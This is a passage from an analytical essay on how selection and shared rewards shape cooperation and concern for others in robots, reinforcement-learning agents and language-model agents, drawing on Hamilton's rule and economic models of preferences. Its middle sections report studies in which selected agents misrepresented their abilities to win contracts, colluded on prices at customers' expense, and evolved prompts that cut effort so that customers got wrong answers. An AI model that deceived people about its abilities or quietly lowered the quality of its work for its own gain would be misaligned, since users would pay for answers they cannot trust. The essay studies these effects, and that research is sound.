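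Sorting also depended on an accurate measure of cooperativeness, which may not exist outside a simulation. The shared reward network did not need one. Each of the five agents had its own policy, which evolution selected by that agent's score. All five used the same reward network, which evolution selected by the group's total score. In terms of Hamilton's rule, r was 1 for the reward network even though the agents' policies differed.

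The researchers changed two things at once by sharing the network and selecting it by the group's total. Waibel and colleagues' 2009 experiment suggests that sharing alone may have been enough, because the level of selection made no difference among clones. But a single shared reward network may not always be best. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), McKee and colleagues found in 2020 that groups earned more in Cleanup when their members had different social preferences.

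The evolved rewards also differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other agents' success rewarding. The Harvest reward networks were more complex and had two parts with opposing effects, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from taking too many apples. A designer who assumed that one kind of concern for others would suit every situation might have missed this difference.

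### Building in concern for others

Recent successors have mostly built concern for others into the reward by hand instead of letting it evolve, as Rosseau and colleagues did with their kinship-weighted rewards. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the rule as a design principle, replacing fitness with productivity and genetic relatedness with a measure based on the agents' tasks. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) uses a similar condition to decide when a robot should accept a worse route to benefit its team. Because such systems are designed to apply Hamilton's rule, they are not evidence that selection follows it.

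Knowing that another agent is in need does not seem to be enough to make an agent help. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) simulated two agents, only one of which had access to food. The agent with food earned reward for regulating its own energy. Seeing its partner's energy level did not lead it to share, but it did share when its partner's state directly affected its own. This work was inspired by brown capuchin monkeys that shared food through a mesh, and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) continues it.

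Wang and colleagues had assumed that agents could see exactly how much reward others received. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose removed that assumption in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026). Each agent learned to predict its own reward, then used the same predictions to estimate how well other agents were doing, based on what it saw happen to them. The researchers chose how much the agents cared about these estimates.

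The best of these agents outperformed ordinary self-interested learners in versions of Cleanup and Harvest, and in a third game in which some agents had to lose reward by pulling a lever to let others escape. In Cleanup and the escape game, they did as well as agents that could see others' true rewards. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards got more reward in total, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

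The method is most accurate when every agent gets reward from the same events. When they don't, an agent estimates how much it would itself have earned in the other agent's place. An AI agent that judged people's welfare this way could care about its estimate and still give people things they did not want.

Learning agents can sometimes cooperate without any built-in concern for others. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested learners cooperate because they value future rewards over short-term temptation. Group size can also matter. In the first stage of experiments by Willis and colleagues, before agents exchanged any rewards, groups of two to four managed a version of Harvest well in all five runs, but groups of five to seven depleted it.

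A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that picking an apple gains an agent 1 point but reduces regrowth by 5 points, a loss the group shares equally. In a group of four, the agent's share of the loss is 1.25 points, so it does better by leaving the apple, and the group's restraint can be entirely self-interested. In a group of seven, its share is only about 0.7 points, so it does better by picking the apple.

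### What simple agents can show about motives

These experiments are strong evidence that changing who shares the gains can change which behaviour evolves. In the food-sharing experiment, a change in relatedness alone could make robots evolve to give food away instead of keeping it, even with the same robots, task and payoffs. It is less certain how far such results carry over to other settings. Floreano and Keller warn that evolved robots may exploit peculiarities of their environment and do much worse elsewhere.

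The robot experiments provide much less evidence about motives. The controllers in the token and signalling experiments had fewer than 15 neurons, and nothing suggests that they could represent another robot's welfare or the process that selected them. Such a robot could not help others as part of a plan to get itself copied.

An agent that can reason might push large tokens in a team of clones either because it cared about its team-mates or because it wanted only to have its own genome copied. Researchers could try to tell which motive it had by moving it to a team of strangers under individual selection and making sure it understood the change.

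Even in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the evolved inner reward does not show what the agents wanted. An agent rewarded when others got apples might have learned to value their success, or it might have learned only to clean whenever the water was dirty. These two kinds of agent would behave differently in a version of Cleanup where cleaning no longer made apples grow and the agents had enough information to know it.

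## Experiments with language models under selection

Language models can reason about their partners and payoffs, which the robots and simulated animals could not. They also start with habits learned from human text. Selection can work by copying some prompts or models and dropping others, which leaves each model's weights unchanged, or by training, which changes the weights. The difference matters because a user can replace a selfish prompt, but a habit stored in the weights may persist whatever the prompt says.

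### Strategies passed from one generation to the next

In an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language-model agents play a donor game, in which each agent decides how much of its resources to give away. The top half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading advice from the survivors. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, over 10 generations cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents and did not rise reliably among Gemini 1.5 agents.

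The same selection rule therefore had opposite effects on different models. It's also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New agents might have written more generous strategies in each generation even if a random half had survived, which would be transmission, not selection, in the Price equation. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged the problem but had no control group with random survival.

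GPT-4o agents did keep cooperating in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, where 50 of them played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks that determined who met whom. Their strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi, which replicated and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network, but its stability depended heavily on the network. This result fits the shared-gains view, because a network can produce assortment if successful prompts spread mainly to neighbours. Reciprocity could also explain it, since the agents met repeatedly.

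In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents started with instructions to be altruistic or selfish and could imitate peers that earned more. Altruistic groups did better in harsh environments, and selfish groups did better in rich ones. One possible reason is that waste harms a group less when resources are plentiful.

### Users who copy better-paid assistants

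Researchers can study much larger populations if each agent's strategy is a short program, because running a program takes far less compute than querying a model in every round. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies and then turn them into code. They requested a collective attitude in half of the prompts, using words such as "altruistic", and a selfish one in the other half. The models produced 9,216 programs.

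The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a preferred model and attitude. In every generation, the users' assistants played at least four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then looked at one other user's results. The better those results were, the more likely the user was to copy the other user's model and attitude. Users who switched got a new program of the chosen kind, not an exact copy, because people rarely know what strategy their assistant is following. Occasional random switches kept every option available.

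Each game lasted 20 rounds:

- **Public goods:** Contributing costs a player 1 and adds 2 to a pot, which the whole group shares equally.
- **Collective risk:** Contributing costs a player 1, and everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes.
- **Common pool:** Players harvest a shared resource, and heavy harvesting leaves less to grow back.

The table shows the averages after about 2,000 generations. Welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%).

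| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why the collective attitude did better in small groups in the public goods and common pool games. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four will contain only collective agents, while a group of 64 almost never will. When all-collective groups earn much more than others, users may copy their members, even though collective agents do worse than selfish ones in mixed groups.

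This can't be the whole explanation for the public goods game. Each unit contributed produces 2 for the group, so agents that always contribute would spread only if r were above 1/2. In random groups of four, r is only 1/4, so these agents should disappear.

The collective strategies probably survived because many of them did not always contribute. A typical strategy from Claude contributed in the first round, kept contributing if at least half of the other players had done so in the previous round, and otherwise contributed less often. This is closer to reciprocity than to altruism, and it works better in small groups. In a group of four, a player who stops contributing is one of only three partners for each other member, so the others may well respond, while in a group of 64 hardly anyone would.

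Group size also changes how much a player loses by contributing. In the public goods game, a player gets back 0.5 of each unit it contributes in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. In the collective-risk game, a single player's choice is less likely to decide the outcome in a large group. If each of the other players contributes half the time, that choice is decisive in 37.5% of groups of four but only about 10% of groups of 64.

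The figures for small groups are also little evidence of selection for the collective attitude. If users had copied each other without regard to payoffs, the collective share would have stayed at about 50% on average, so a share of 40% suggests weak selection against that attitude. In the common pool game, 84% of the users in groups of four ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the collective attitude (43%) and the selfish one (41%). Gemini's strategies did well in small groups with either attitude, so selection mostly favoured Gemini rather than one of the attitudes.

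When Willis and colleagues made users more sensitive to differences in payoff, the collective share generally fell further at both group sizes. Increasing the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which reduces the effect of luck in the choice of partners, made little difference.

### Selection within one table and across many

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept the group size fixed and varied the population size. Each group had six players, who started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reached 120 units, the players kept their remaining units. If it fell short, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with probability p. A fair share of the target was 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

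The researchers had five models play this game, two models at a time, with each model filling one to five seats. They used the results to simulate which model would spread if agents tended to copy others that earned more. As in the experiment by Willis and colleagues, selection changed how common each model was but not its weights.

When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed less than its partners. It usually put in 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. At a catastrophe risk of 90%, the models favoured by selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a randomly mixed population of 30, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at risks of 50% and 90%, and this model almost always contributed exactly its fair share.

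A simplified example shows why population size matters. Suppose that five players contribute 20 units each and a sixth skips the last round, contributing 18. The pool reaches only 118 and misses the target. If the risk of loss is 90%, each of the five has a 10% chance of keeping its remaining 20 units, for an expected payoff of 2. The sixth has the same chance of keeping 22 units, for an expected payoff of 2.2. It has lowered everyone's expected payoff, including its own, but its strategy spreads because it still does slightly better than everyone it competes with.

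Now suppose the population has seven agents, and every table is a random six of them. Each fair-share player avoids the skipper in one game out of six, earning 20 in that game and 2 in the others. Its average payoff is 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 20 = 5, well above the skipper's 2.2. In a population of 30, the average rises to about 17. This agrees with the full simulation, in which the favoured model changed once the population reached seven or eight agents.

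A population with only one table resembles the earlier case in which each group had a fixed number of places in the next generation. An agent is not penalized for damaging its own group if all its competitors are in that group.

Gemini's success in the larger population does not require altruism. When the risk of loss is 90%, a player whose contribution is needed to reach the target gives up 2 units in the last round to protect its remaining 20. Contributing therefore benefits both the player and the others. In a single round of the public goods game, a player has no such self-interested reason to contribute.

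A larger market would not necessarily favour fair contributors. At a risk of 10%, selection favoured Qwen at both population sizes, although its payoffs were far below the best possible. The winner could also change if selection was weak or if the researchers removed one of the candidate models.

Huynh and colleagues also cite *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), in which Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues found that prompts shifted to defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial when selection acted on whole groups. This is the closest language-model counterpart to the experiments on hens. It supports the prediction that changing the unit of selection can reverse the outcome, at least for prompts.

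### A market that charged only for length

Selection can also harm customers when agents never interact. Pilgrim and colleagues simulated markets in which 20 agents answered arithmetic questions such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts.

Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the accuracy market, it was fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the token market, there was no fine, but it paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. Agents that ran out of money left the market. The researchers replaced each one by picking the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents and asking Claude to rewrite it with some variation.

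The original prompts gave the right answer 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens. An average agent with these prompts lost about 215 units per round in the accuracy market and 209 in the token market, so it could survive only a few rounds in either.

A third, neutral condition had no payments. Each round, the researchers replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of random survivors. The table shows the changes over 25 rounds, averaged over ten runs of each condition.

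| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the token market, working through a problem cost the agent money and helped only the customer, who paid the same for a wrong answer. Prompts that discouraged this therefore spread. One included "You are a silent calculator", and another included "Do not write a single word". In eight of the ten runs, all 20 surviving prompts descended from a single founding prompt.

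The neutral condition helps separate the effects of selection and transmission. Its rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, but it may mean Claude's rewriting tended to produce more careful prompts. If so, roughly half of the improvement in the accuracy market came from rewriting, not selection. In the token market, selection must have overcome any such tendency, so the fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection's effect than the rise to 94%.

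The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, and the model that rewrote their prompts did not know the rules either, so the agents could not have been scheming or trying to win. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the result to selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's sense because it increased the spread of the prompts at the customers' expense, but the behaviour required no selfish drive.

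Nobody in the token market checked the answers, so this is an extreme case. A rough calculation shows how much checking might be enough. Suppose an agent must choose between the average behaviours at the end of each market, either using 443 tokens and being right 94% of the time or using 160 tokens and being right 10% of the time. Careful work costs 283 units more per question and avoids an average of 0.84 wrong answers. It is more profitable if the expected fine for a wrong answer is above 283/0.84, or about 337 units. With a fine of 500 units, customers would have to catch about two thirds of the errors.

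The experiment used only one model and one kind of task. Pilgrim and colleagues also expected the effect it showed, because models do arithmetic better when they write out their working. Correlations between other traits may be harder to predict.

In two related studies, agents' instructions changed in other ways. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying et al., 2026), agents bidding for contracts reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Because each agent revised itself, the change did not depend on some agents replacing others. Tian (2026) had a language model write strategic guidance for two sellers, who used it to coordinate their prices. The sellers cooperated with each other, but any gain from higher prices would have come from their customers.

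### Cooperation before and after post-training

Training a model can change how it behaves in games even when the training has another purpose. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers may then train it on people's preferences or on reward.

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared released versions of seven small open models from before post-training, after fine-tuning and after further training. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in seven games. They could see the last two rounds in one condition and the last 40 in another.

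The table gives the cooperation rates in five of these games when the models could see 40 rounds, using the payoffs most favourable to cooperation that the researchers tested. In the donation game, for example, a player who gave lost 1 and two others received 2.4 in total, which is close to the running example of a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3.

| Game | Before post-training | After fine-tuning | After preferences or reward |
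|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 43% | 42% |
| Common pool | 68% | 31% | 24% |
| Donation | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| Volunteering (one volunteer is enough) | 81% | 52% | 46% |
| Joint project (needs enough members) | 87% | 81% | 85% |

A longer record of the game also reduced cooperation more in post-trained models. On average, showing 40 rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point before post-training, 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 points after the further training. Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop may be the cause. If a model stops cooperating after its partner defects, the partner then sees a defection too, and neither may start cooperating again.

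These results are limited evidence about the effects of reward, because most of the extra decline appeared after fine-tuning, which trains models to imitate example answers rather than to succeed in games. Developers had generally trained these models to follow instructions or solve mathematical problems, so the change in cooperation was probably a side effect.

The high cooperation rates before post-training may also reflect a poor grasp of the games. In the donation game, these models gave 54% of the time whether the total benefit was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times. An agent that cared about its partners, or about its own payoff, would have more reason to give when the benefit was larger. The models were not choosing completely at random, since they cooperated much more in some games than in others. Still, some of the apparent loss of generosity after post-training could be due to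 the models understanding the games better.

Testing a model on a single decision can give the wrong impression of how it behaves in repeated play. In the public goods game, models that had received the further training contributed about 9 percentage points more than fine-tuned ones in one isolated decision, but about 1 point less in repeated play. The volunteering game showed a similar reversal on average, and the comparison shifted in the same direction in all seven model families.

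The decline is not inevitable either. Liu and colleagues followed one model, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages of training. A late stage of reinforcement learning on instruction following increased its cooperation in both single decisions and repeated play. Its cooperation still fell more than the untrained version's when it was given a longer history, so training had restored the level of cooperation without removing the sensitivity to past defections.

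### Training on a game's payoffs

Reward can have a more direct effect when it comes from the game itself. In the coin-splitting study described earlier, Piche and colleagues found that training models on their own payoffs made them greedy, while training them on the joint payoff made them cooperative but easy to exploit. Their alternative, Advantage Alignment, usually avoided both problems.

Piche and colleagues changed model weights, while Celiktemel and colleagues selected prompts. In both experiments, agents tended to defect when individual success counted and to cooperate when group success counted. The prompt changes are easier to reverse, because replacing an evolved prompt immediately restores the original model. Undoing greedy behaviour learned in the weights requires further training or a return to an earlier version.

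According to Pilgrim and colleagues, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned agents to compete for the approval of simulated audiences and found that harmful behaviour increased along with approval. As in the token market, selecting for one trait changed another.

### Loyalty, habit and concern for others

Groups of agents can get poor results without selection or selfish drives. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara and colleagues tested four simulated settings with shared resources and found that groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

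The running example suggests one reason. Suppose an agent can make one user lose 1 so that another gains 3. An agent that serves both users will do it, because together they gain 2, but an agent that serves only the first user will refuse. The two agents could have the same weights and the same drive to help the people they work for, yet the one that refuses would look selfish to an observer.

Cooperative behaviour can be just as misleading. Huynh and colleagues included games with no risk of catastrophe, in which contributing reduced the player's own payoff and helped nobody. Four of the five models contributed anyway. Gemini contributed its usual 20 units, half of what it had. Neither caution nor concern for the other players can explain Gemini's choice in these games. It may simply have had a habit of contributing an equal share.

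That habit depended on the prompt. In a version of the game with neutral wording, Gemini contributed 19.9 units on average at zero risk and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18. When the researchers added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered, the averages fell to 1.4 and 0.3. Several models could correctly identify which choice paid more at each level of risk but kept contributing almost the same amount.

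Selection favoured Gemini in the larger population because its habit suited high-risk games. If the risk then disappeared, Gemini might keep paying with no benefit. An agent that understood the risk had gone would stop, whether it wanted to benefit the group or only to maximise its own payoff.

Liu and colleagues found a similar sign of habit. They told post-trained models that a public goods game was in its final round, when withholding a contribution always earns more and nobody can respond later. Showing the models what had happened in earlier rounds still reduced their contributions by about 12 to 16 percentage points on average, although the effect varied widely between model families. The models seemed to be reacting to past behaviour. Calculating future gains could not explain this, but a drive to punish defectors or a learned tendency to copy others might.

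Results are also ambiguous in more realistic settings. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven environments to see whether they considered the welfare of other AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most apparent concern. It was the most likely to support a subagent (an agent working under its direction) that expressed distress and to build protections for other models into its experiments on them.

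Opus 4.8 helped more when it gave up less by helping, and both it and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for their own model family than for others. Hamilton's rule predicts this pattern in agents that evolved under selection for helping kin. But the experiment does not show that such selection produced the pattern in these models, which could have learned from human text to favour those similar to themselves.

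Cassel and colleagues define welfare regard as considering others for their own sake, but they measure only behaviour consistent with it. A model that comforts a distressed subagent might want the subagent to be well. It might also have learned that people rate supportive replies highly, or it might expect a calmer subagent to finish the task sooner.

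## When caring about others can survive selection as an end in itself

Agents that behave the same way get the same reward whatever their motives, so selection can favour concern for others as an end only if that concern changes what an agent does and the agent does better as a result. Philosophers and economists have studied when the motive makes a difference, mostly with people and other animals in mind.

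### Why a parent might care for the child's own sake

In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and Wilson argue that natural selection probably gave people some ultimate desires for the well-being of others. They focus on parental care, which usually isn't evolutionary altruism, so their argument doesn't depend on whether such altruism exists. Stich's *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006) sets out their reasoning in detail and criticises it.

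Human children need years of help, so selection must somehow have made parents want to give it. Sober and Wilson consider three ways this could have happened:

- **Altruism:** The parent wants the child to do well for the child's own sake.
- **Hedonism:** The parent ultimately wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, but feels good when the child does well and bad when it does badly.
- **Pluralism:** The parent has both kinds of motive.

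They see no reason why altruism would have been less likely to arise than hedonism, or would have used more energy. But they think it would have been more reliable, for four reasons. A hedonistic parent might believe that the child was in trouble without feeling distressed. The distress might also be too weak to compete with pleasures such as eating ice cream. A parent with both altruistic and hedonistic motives would have a backup if one failed. Finally, a hedonistic parent who helped and felt no better might learn to help less.

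### Stich's reply

Stich rejects the arguments about missing feelings, weak feelings and backups. Selection often uses feelings to control important behaviour. For example, it gave animals fear instead of an ultimate desire to protect themselves from danger. It also made the fear of a tiger much stronger than the fear of stubbing a toe while running away. Altruistic parents would need similar fine-tuning, because their desire to help the child would have to outweigh their other ultimate desires. Backups are useful but use up resources, and people have only one heart and one liver.

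He takes the argument about learning much more seriously. A hedonistic parent, unlike an altruistic one, has to believe something like "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad". Evidence or a mistaken theory could undermine that belief, and the parent would then stop caring for the child, except by accident.

Stich replies that the link between helping and feeling better might not be an ordinary belief. Some of the mind's representations guide behaviour but hardly respond to evidence or argument. For example, people can be mistaken about the grammar of their own language and still speak it correctly, because the rules they use are stored separately from their beliefs about grammar. If selection had stored the link between helping and relief in this way, it would not weaken when helping failed to bring relief. The desire to help would still be instrumental, but it would be as dependable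 as an ultimate desire. Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson's argument leaves open whether parents are egoists.

His reply seems right, but it protects only the desire to help, and a parent could still find other ways to feel better. A parent who ultimately wanted to end their own distress could take a drug that dulled it, or avoid news of the child. Neither would satisfy a parent who wanted the child to be well. Caring about others as an end in itself is therefore more robust where agents have many ways to satisfy a selfish desire, although our ancestors may have had few.

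Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, later argued that even if some or all human groups have such altruistic desires, evolution alone may not explain them. People might, for instance, acquire them partly by learning their culture's norms.

### When others can see what an agent wants

Economists study the question with a kind of mathematical model that Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992. Agents choose actions according to their preferences, the actions determine their payoffs, and the payoffs determine which preferences spread. An agent may care about anything, including its partner's payoff, but selection depends only on its own payoff. Even so, agents that want only a high payoff for themselves often don't win if agents can see one another's preferences.

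The main example in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, is a simple case studied by Bester and Güth (1998). Two agents each choose how hard to work, and each one's effort makes the other's more productive. Suppose an agent's payoff is its own effort multiplied by (6 + half its partner's effort − its own effort). A self-interested agent tries to maximise its own payoff. An altruist, in this example, tries to maximise its own payoff plus one third of its partner's. Both agents know each other's preferences.

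| Pair | Payoff to a self-interested agent | Payoff to an altruist |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-interested agents | 16 | – |
| One of each | 16.74 | 16.07 |
| Two altruists | – | 16.88 |

An altruist paired with a self-interested agent does worse than its partner. But a rare altruist in a self-interested population still earns 16.07, while nearly everyone else earns 16, so altruism spreads. Once altruists are common, a rare self-interested agent earns 16.74 while the altruists earn 16.88, so altruism also lasts. Altruism succeeds because the partner can see that the altruist will work harder, which makes it worthwhile for the partner to work harder too.

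The same process can favour spite. If each unit of one agent's effort instead lowers the return on each unit of the other's effort by 1, the stable weight is minus one third. Agents then want each other to do badly, and each earns about 3.4 instead of the 4 that two self-interested agents would earn.

In a one-shot version of the running example, a self-interested partner never helps, so visible generosity to everyone gains nothing. Concern that extends only to others who share it can still spread. Non-helpers earn 0 with one another. A few mutants that recognise and help only their own kind also earn 0 with non-helpers but 2 with each other. Economists call this a "secret handshake". As DiGiovanni and colleagues explain, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) showed that if preferences are visible and can take any form, such mutants can invade any population that misses out on possible gains.

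When an agent's preferences are hidden, its partner cannot respond to them, so an altruist only loses by helping. Ok and Vega-Redondo's *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (2001) compared hidden and visible preferences. According to its working-paper version, self-interested preferences can be unstable when preferences are visible and agents interact in subgroups, but are stable in a large set of environments when preferences are hidden. Dekel and his co-authors also found that self-interest prevails when preferences are hidden and agents meet at random.

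### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden but did not assume that agents meet at random. Their main result is that selection then favours a mixture of self-interest and a kind of morality. Let x be an agent's own action, y its partner's action and p(x, y) the agent's payoff. The stable agent chooses x to maximise:

(1 − k) p(x, y) + k p(x, x)

Here p(x, y) is the payoff the agent actually expects, and p(x, x) is the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does. The agent's degree of morality is k, a number between 0 and 1. An agent with k = 0 is purely self-interested, while one with k = 1 does whatever would be best if everyone did it, which resembles Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everyone to follow.

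The stable value of k equals the degree of assortment, which is r in Hamilton's rule in the earlier model, where helpers tend to meet other helpers.

In the running example, let x and y be the probabilities that the agent and its partner help. The agent's payoff is p(x, y) = −x + 3y. If both acted as the agent does, it would get p(x, x) = −x + 3x = 2x. The agent therefore maximises:

(1 − k)(−x + 3y) + 2kx

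Raising x by one unit changes this by −(1 − k) + 2k, or 3k − 1. The agent helps if k is greater than 1/3, whatever it expects its partner to do.

Such agents are stable because a mutant could not do better by acting differently. If k and the degree of assortment are both 0.5, everyone helps and earns 2. A rare agent that never helps meets a helper only half the time, so it earns 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If both numbers are 0.2, nobody helps and everyone earns 0, while a rare helper would earn 0.2 × 3 − 1 = −0.4.

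Family ties can create assortment through upbringing as well as genes. If each child takes its values from one parent at random, a sibling of a child with a rare value has about an even chance of sharing it. The degree of assortment is therefore 1/2, the same as the siblings' genetic relatedness.

Assortment can also come from where people find partners. In an example from Alger and Weibull, a teacher changes the values of 40 students in a class of 100, and graduates choose a classmate as a business partner half the time. The degree of assortment is then 0.5 × 39/99, or about 0.2, which is too low for helping in the running example. If graduates always chose classmates, it would be about 0.39, which is high enough.

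Higher values of k can also make an agent give more. Suppose that one of two people, chosen at random, gets 90 units of wealth and the other gets 10, and that fitness rises with the logarithm of wealth. If k were 0, the richer person would give away nothing. They would give 10 units if k were 1/4, about 23 if k were 1/2 and 40 if k were 1. Selection favours the gift because agents of the same type could be on either side, though the giver might be thinking about fairness.

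### Whether a moral agent cares about others

The formula for *Homo moralis* contains only the agent's own payoff, in the actual situation and in an imagined one, so *Homo moralis* is not a motivational altruist. An altruist maximises p(x, y) + a p(y, x), where a is how much it cares about its partner's payoff, p(y, x). This has the same form as the earlier reward that included a share of the other agent's payoff, so in the running example the altruist helps if a is greater than 1/3. *Homo moralis* has the same threshold, but it helps because of what would happen if both agents helped, whereas the altruist helps because of what its partner gains.

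The two motives can lead to different choices when a partner behaves unusually. Alger and Weibull credit the economist Ariel Rubinstein with an example in which two people each choose action A or B and get nothing if they choose the same one. Otherwise, whoever chose A gets 2 and whoever chose B gets 1. A visitor arrives in a country where everybody chooses A. An altruistic visitor would choose B, and so would a self-interested one, so the local person would get 2 and the visitor 1. A fully moral visitor chooses at random, because that would be best if everyone did the same. The local person then gets 1 on average, and the visitor gets 0.5.

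Alger and Weibull suggested that their model could settle which of the two motives evolution would produce, and their theorem appeared to favour morality. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, found a counterexample. Two agents put effort into a joint project whose output depends more on the larger effort than on the smaller. When the degree of assortment is 0.5, the moral agents both choose an effort of 1.5 and earn 3.75. A rare mutant that chooses randomly between 1.45 and 1.55 earns slightly more, about 3.7512, because unequal efforts are more productive. The theorem still holds if one restricts which mutants can appear.

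Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, made a more damaging objection. The original definition of stability compares payoffs in equilibrium, where neither agent would gain by changing its choice. If no equilibrium exists, there is nothing to compare, and the definition counts moral agents as stable anyway. Allowing agents to choose at random fills this gap, and there are two ways to do it:

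- If moral agents imagine their partner making exactly the same choice as they do each time, they sometimes behave differently from altruists. In the joint-project example, altruists then earn more and can take over.
- If moral agents imagine their partner using the same probabilities but choosing independently, altruists cannot displace them. But any equilibrium between two such agents is also an equilibrium between two altruists who care about each other to the same degree.

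A prisoner's dilemma from the 2013 paper illustrates the second case. Two helpers get 5 each, and two non-helpers get 3 each. When a helper meets a non-helper, the helper gets 2 and the non-helper gets 7. If k = 0.5, two moral agents each help with probability 2/3, as would two altruists with a = 0.5.

Concern for a partner's payoff can therefore do at least as well as this kind of morality, but other motives that lead to the same behaviour can do equally well. In the running example, an agent with a fixed habit of helping would earn as much as an agent with either of those motives. Alger and Weibull accept that no preference can be stable against every mutant that behaves the same way. Concern can have an advantage over a habit or a selfish calculation only if something else separates them.

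### When concern does better than calculation

Selection can favour an agent that cares about others over one that helps only when it expects a return, because the second agent can misjudge when a return will come. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1, and that returned favours or a reward then raise it by 3 in nine meetings out of ten. An agent that cares about others helps every time and gains an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 per meeting. An agent that helped only when it expected a return would gain 1.8 if it never made a mistake, but only about 1.6 if it misjudged a tenth of the meetings that bring a return and a tenth of those that don't.

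In this example, concern does better if the calculating agent is wrong more than about 5% of the time. This generalizes Sober and Wilson's point about reliability. Parental care is a favourable case because a parent's fitness depends closely on the child's welfare. The advantage of concern disappears as the calculating agent gets better at predicting when helping will bring a return, or as unrewarded help becomes more common. If half of all meetings brought no return, the calculating agent would have to be wrong more than a third of the time for concern to do better.

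The effort of calculating can also affect whether concern for others survives. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare agents that always take a fixed action with agents that use their preferences to work out what to do. If there is only one kind of game and working out what to do takes more effort, the only stable strategy in their model is the fixed action that two self-interested agents would choose. An agent playing this strategy never needs to deliberate, so concern for others has no role.

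An agent that plays many kinds of game would need a separate fixed rule for each. Suppose learning each rule lowers fitness by 0.1 units, while the ability to work out what to do from a general preference lowers it by 1 unit in total. Fixed rules would then lower fitness less than a general preference for five kinds of game (0.5 units), but more for 20 (2 units). In numerical experiments by DiGiovanni and colleagues, a high enough fitness penalty for each separate rule led populations to evolve general preferences about their partners' payoffs.

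This explains why an agent might have a general preference, but not why the agent would care about others, because wanting a high payoff for oneself is just as general. In the model, concern for others had a further advantage because agents could see one another's preferences. Spite could also evolve, depending on the mix of games.

Mallen pointed out that narrow drives are fast. In trained agents, this speed could favour a direct wish to help over a calculation about reward. It could equally favour a simple habit, and the time saved matters little if training rewards only the final result.

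### Fakes and outsiders

Agents can fake visible concern for others. In the secret handshake, an agent that gave the signal but never helped would gain 3 from each real helper it met, and the helper would lose 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that agents often have reason to send false signals. They assume preferences are visible partly because other researchers have shown that players can, under certain conditions, learn each other's preferences through repeated interaction. Such learning is more plausible between long-term partners than between strangers who meet once.

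They also argue that a penalty for complexity can block the secret handshake. A mutant that imitates the majority, recognises its own kind and then acts differently is more complex than an agent with a fixed action. If the penalty for that extra complexity exceeds what the mutants gain from cooperating, a population can remain stuck with no one cooperating.

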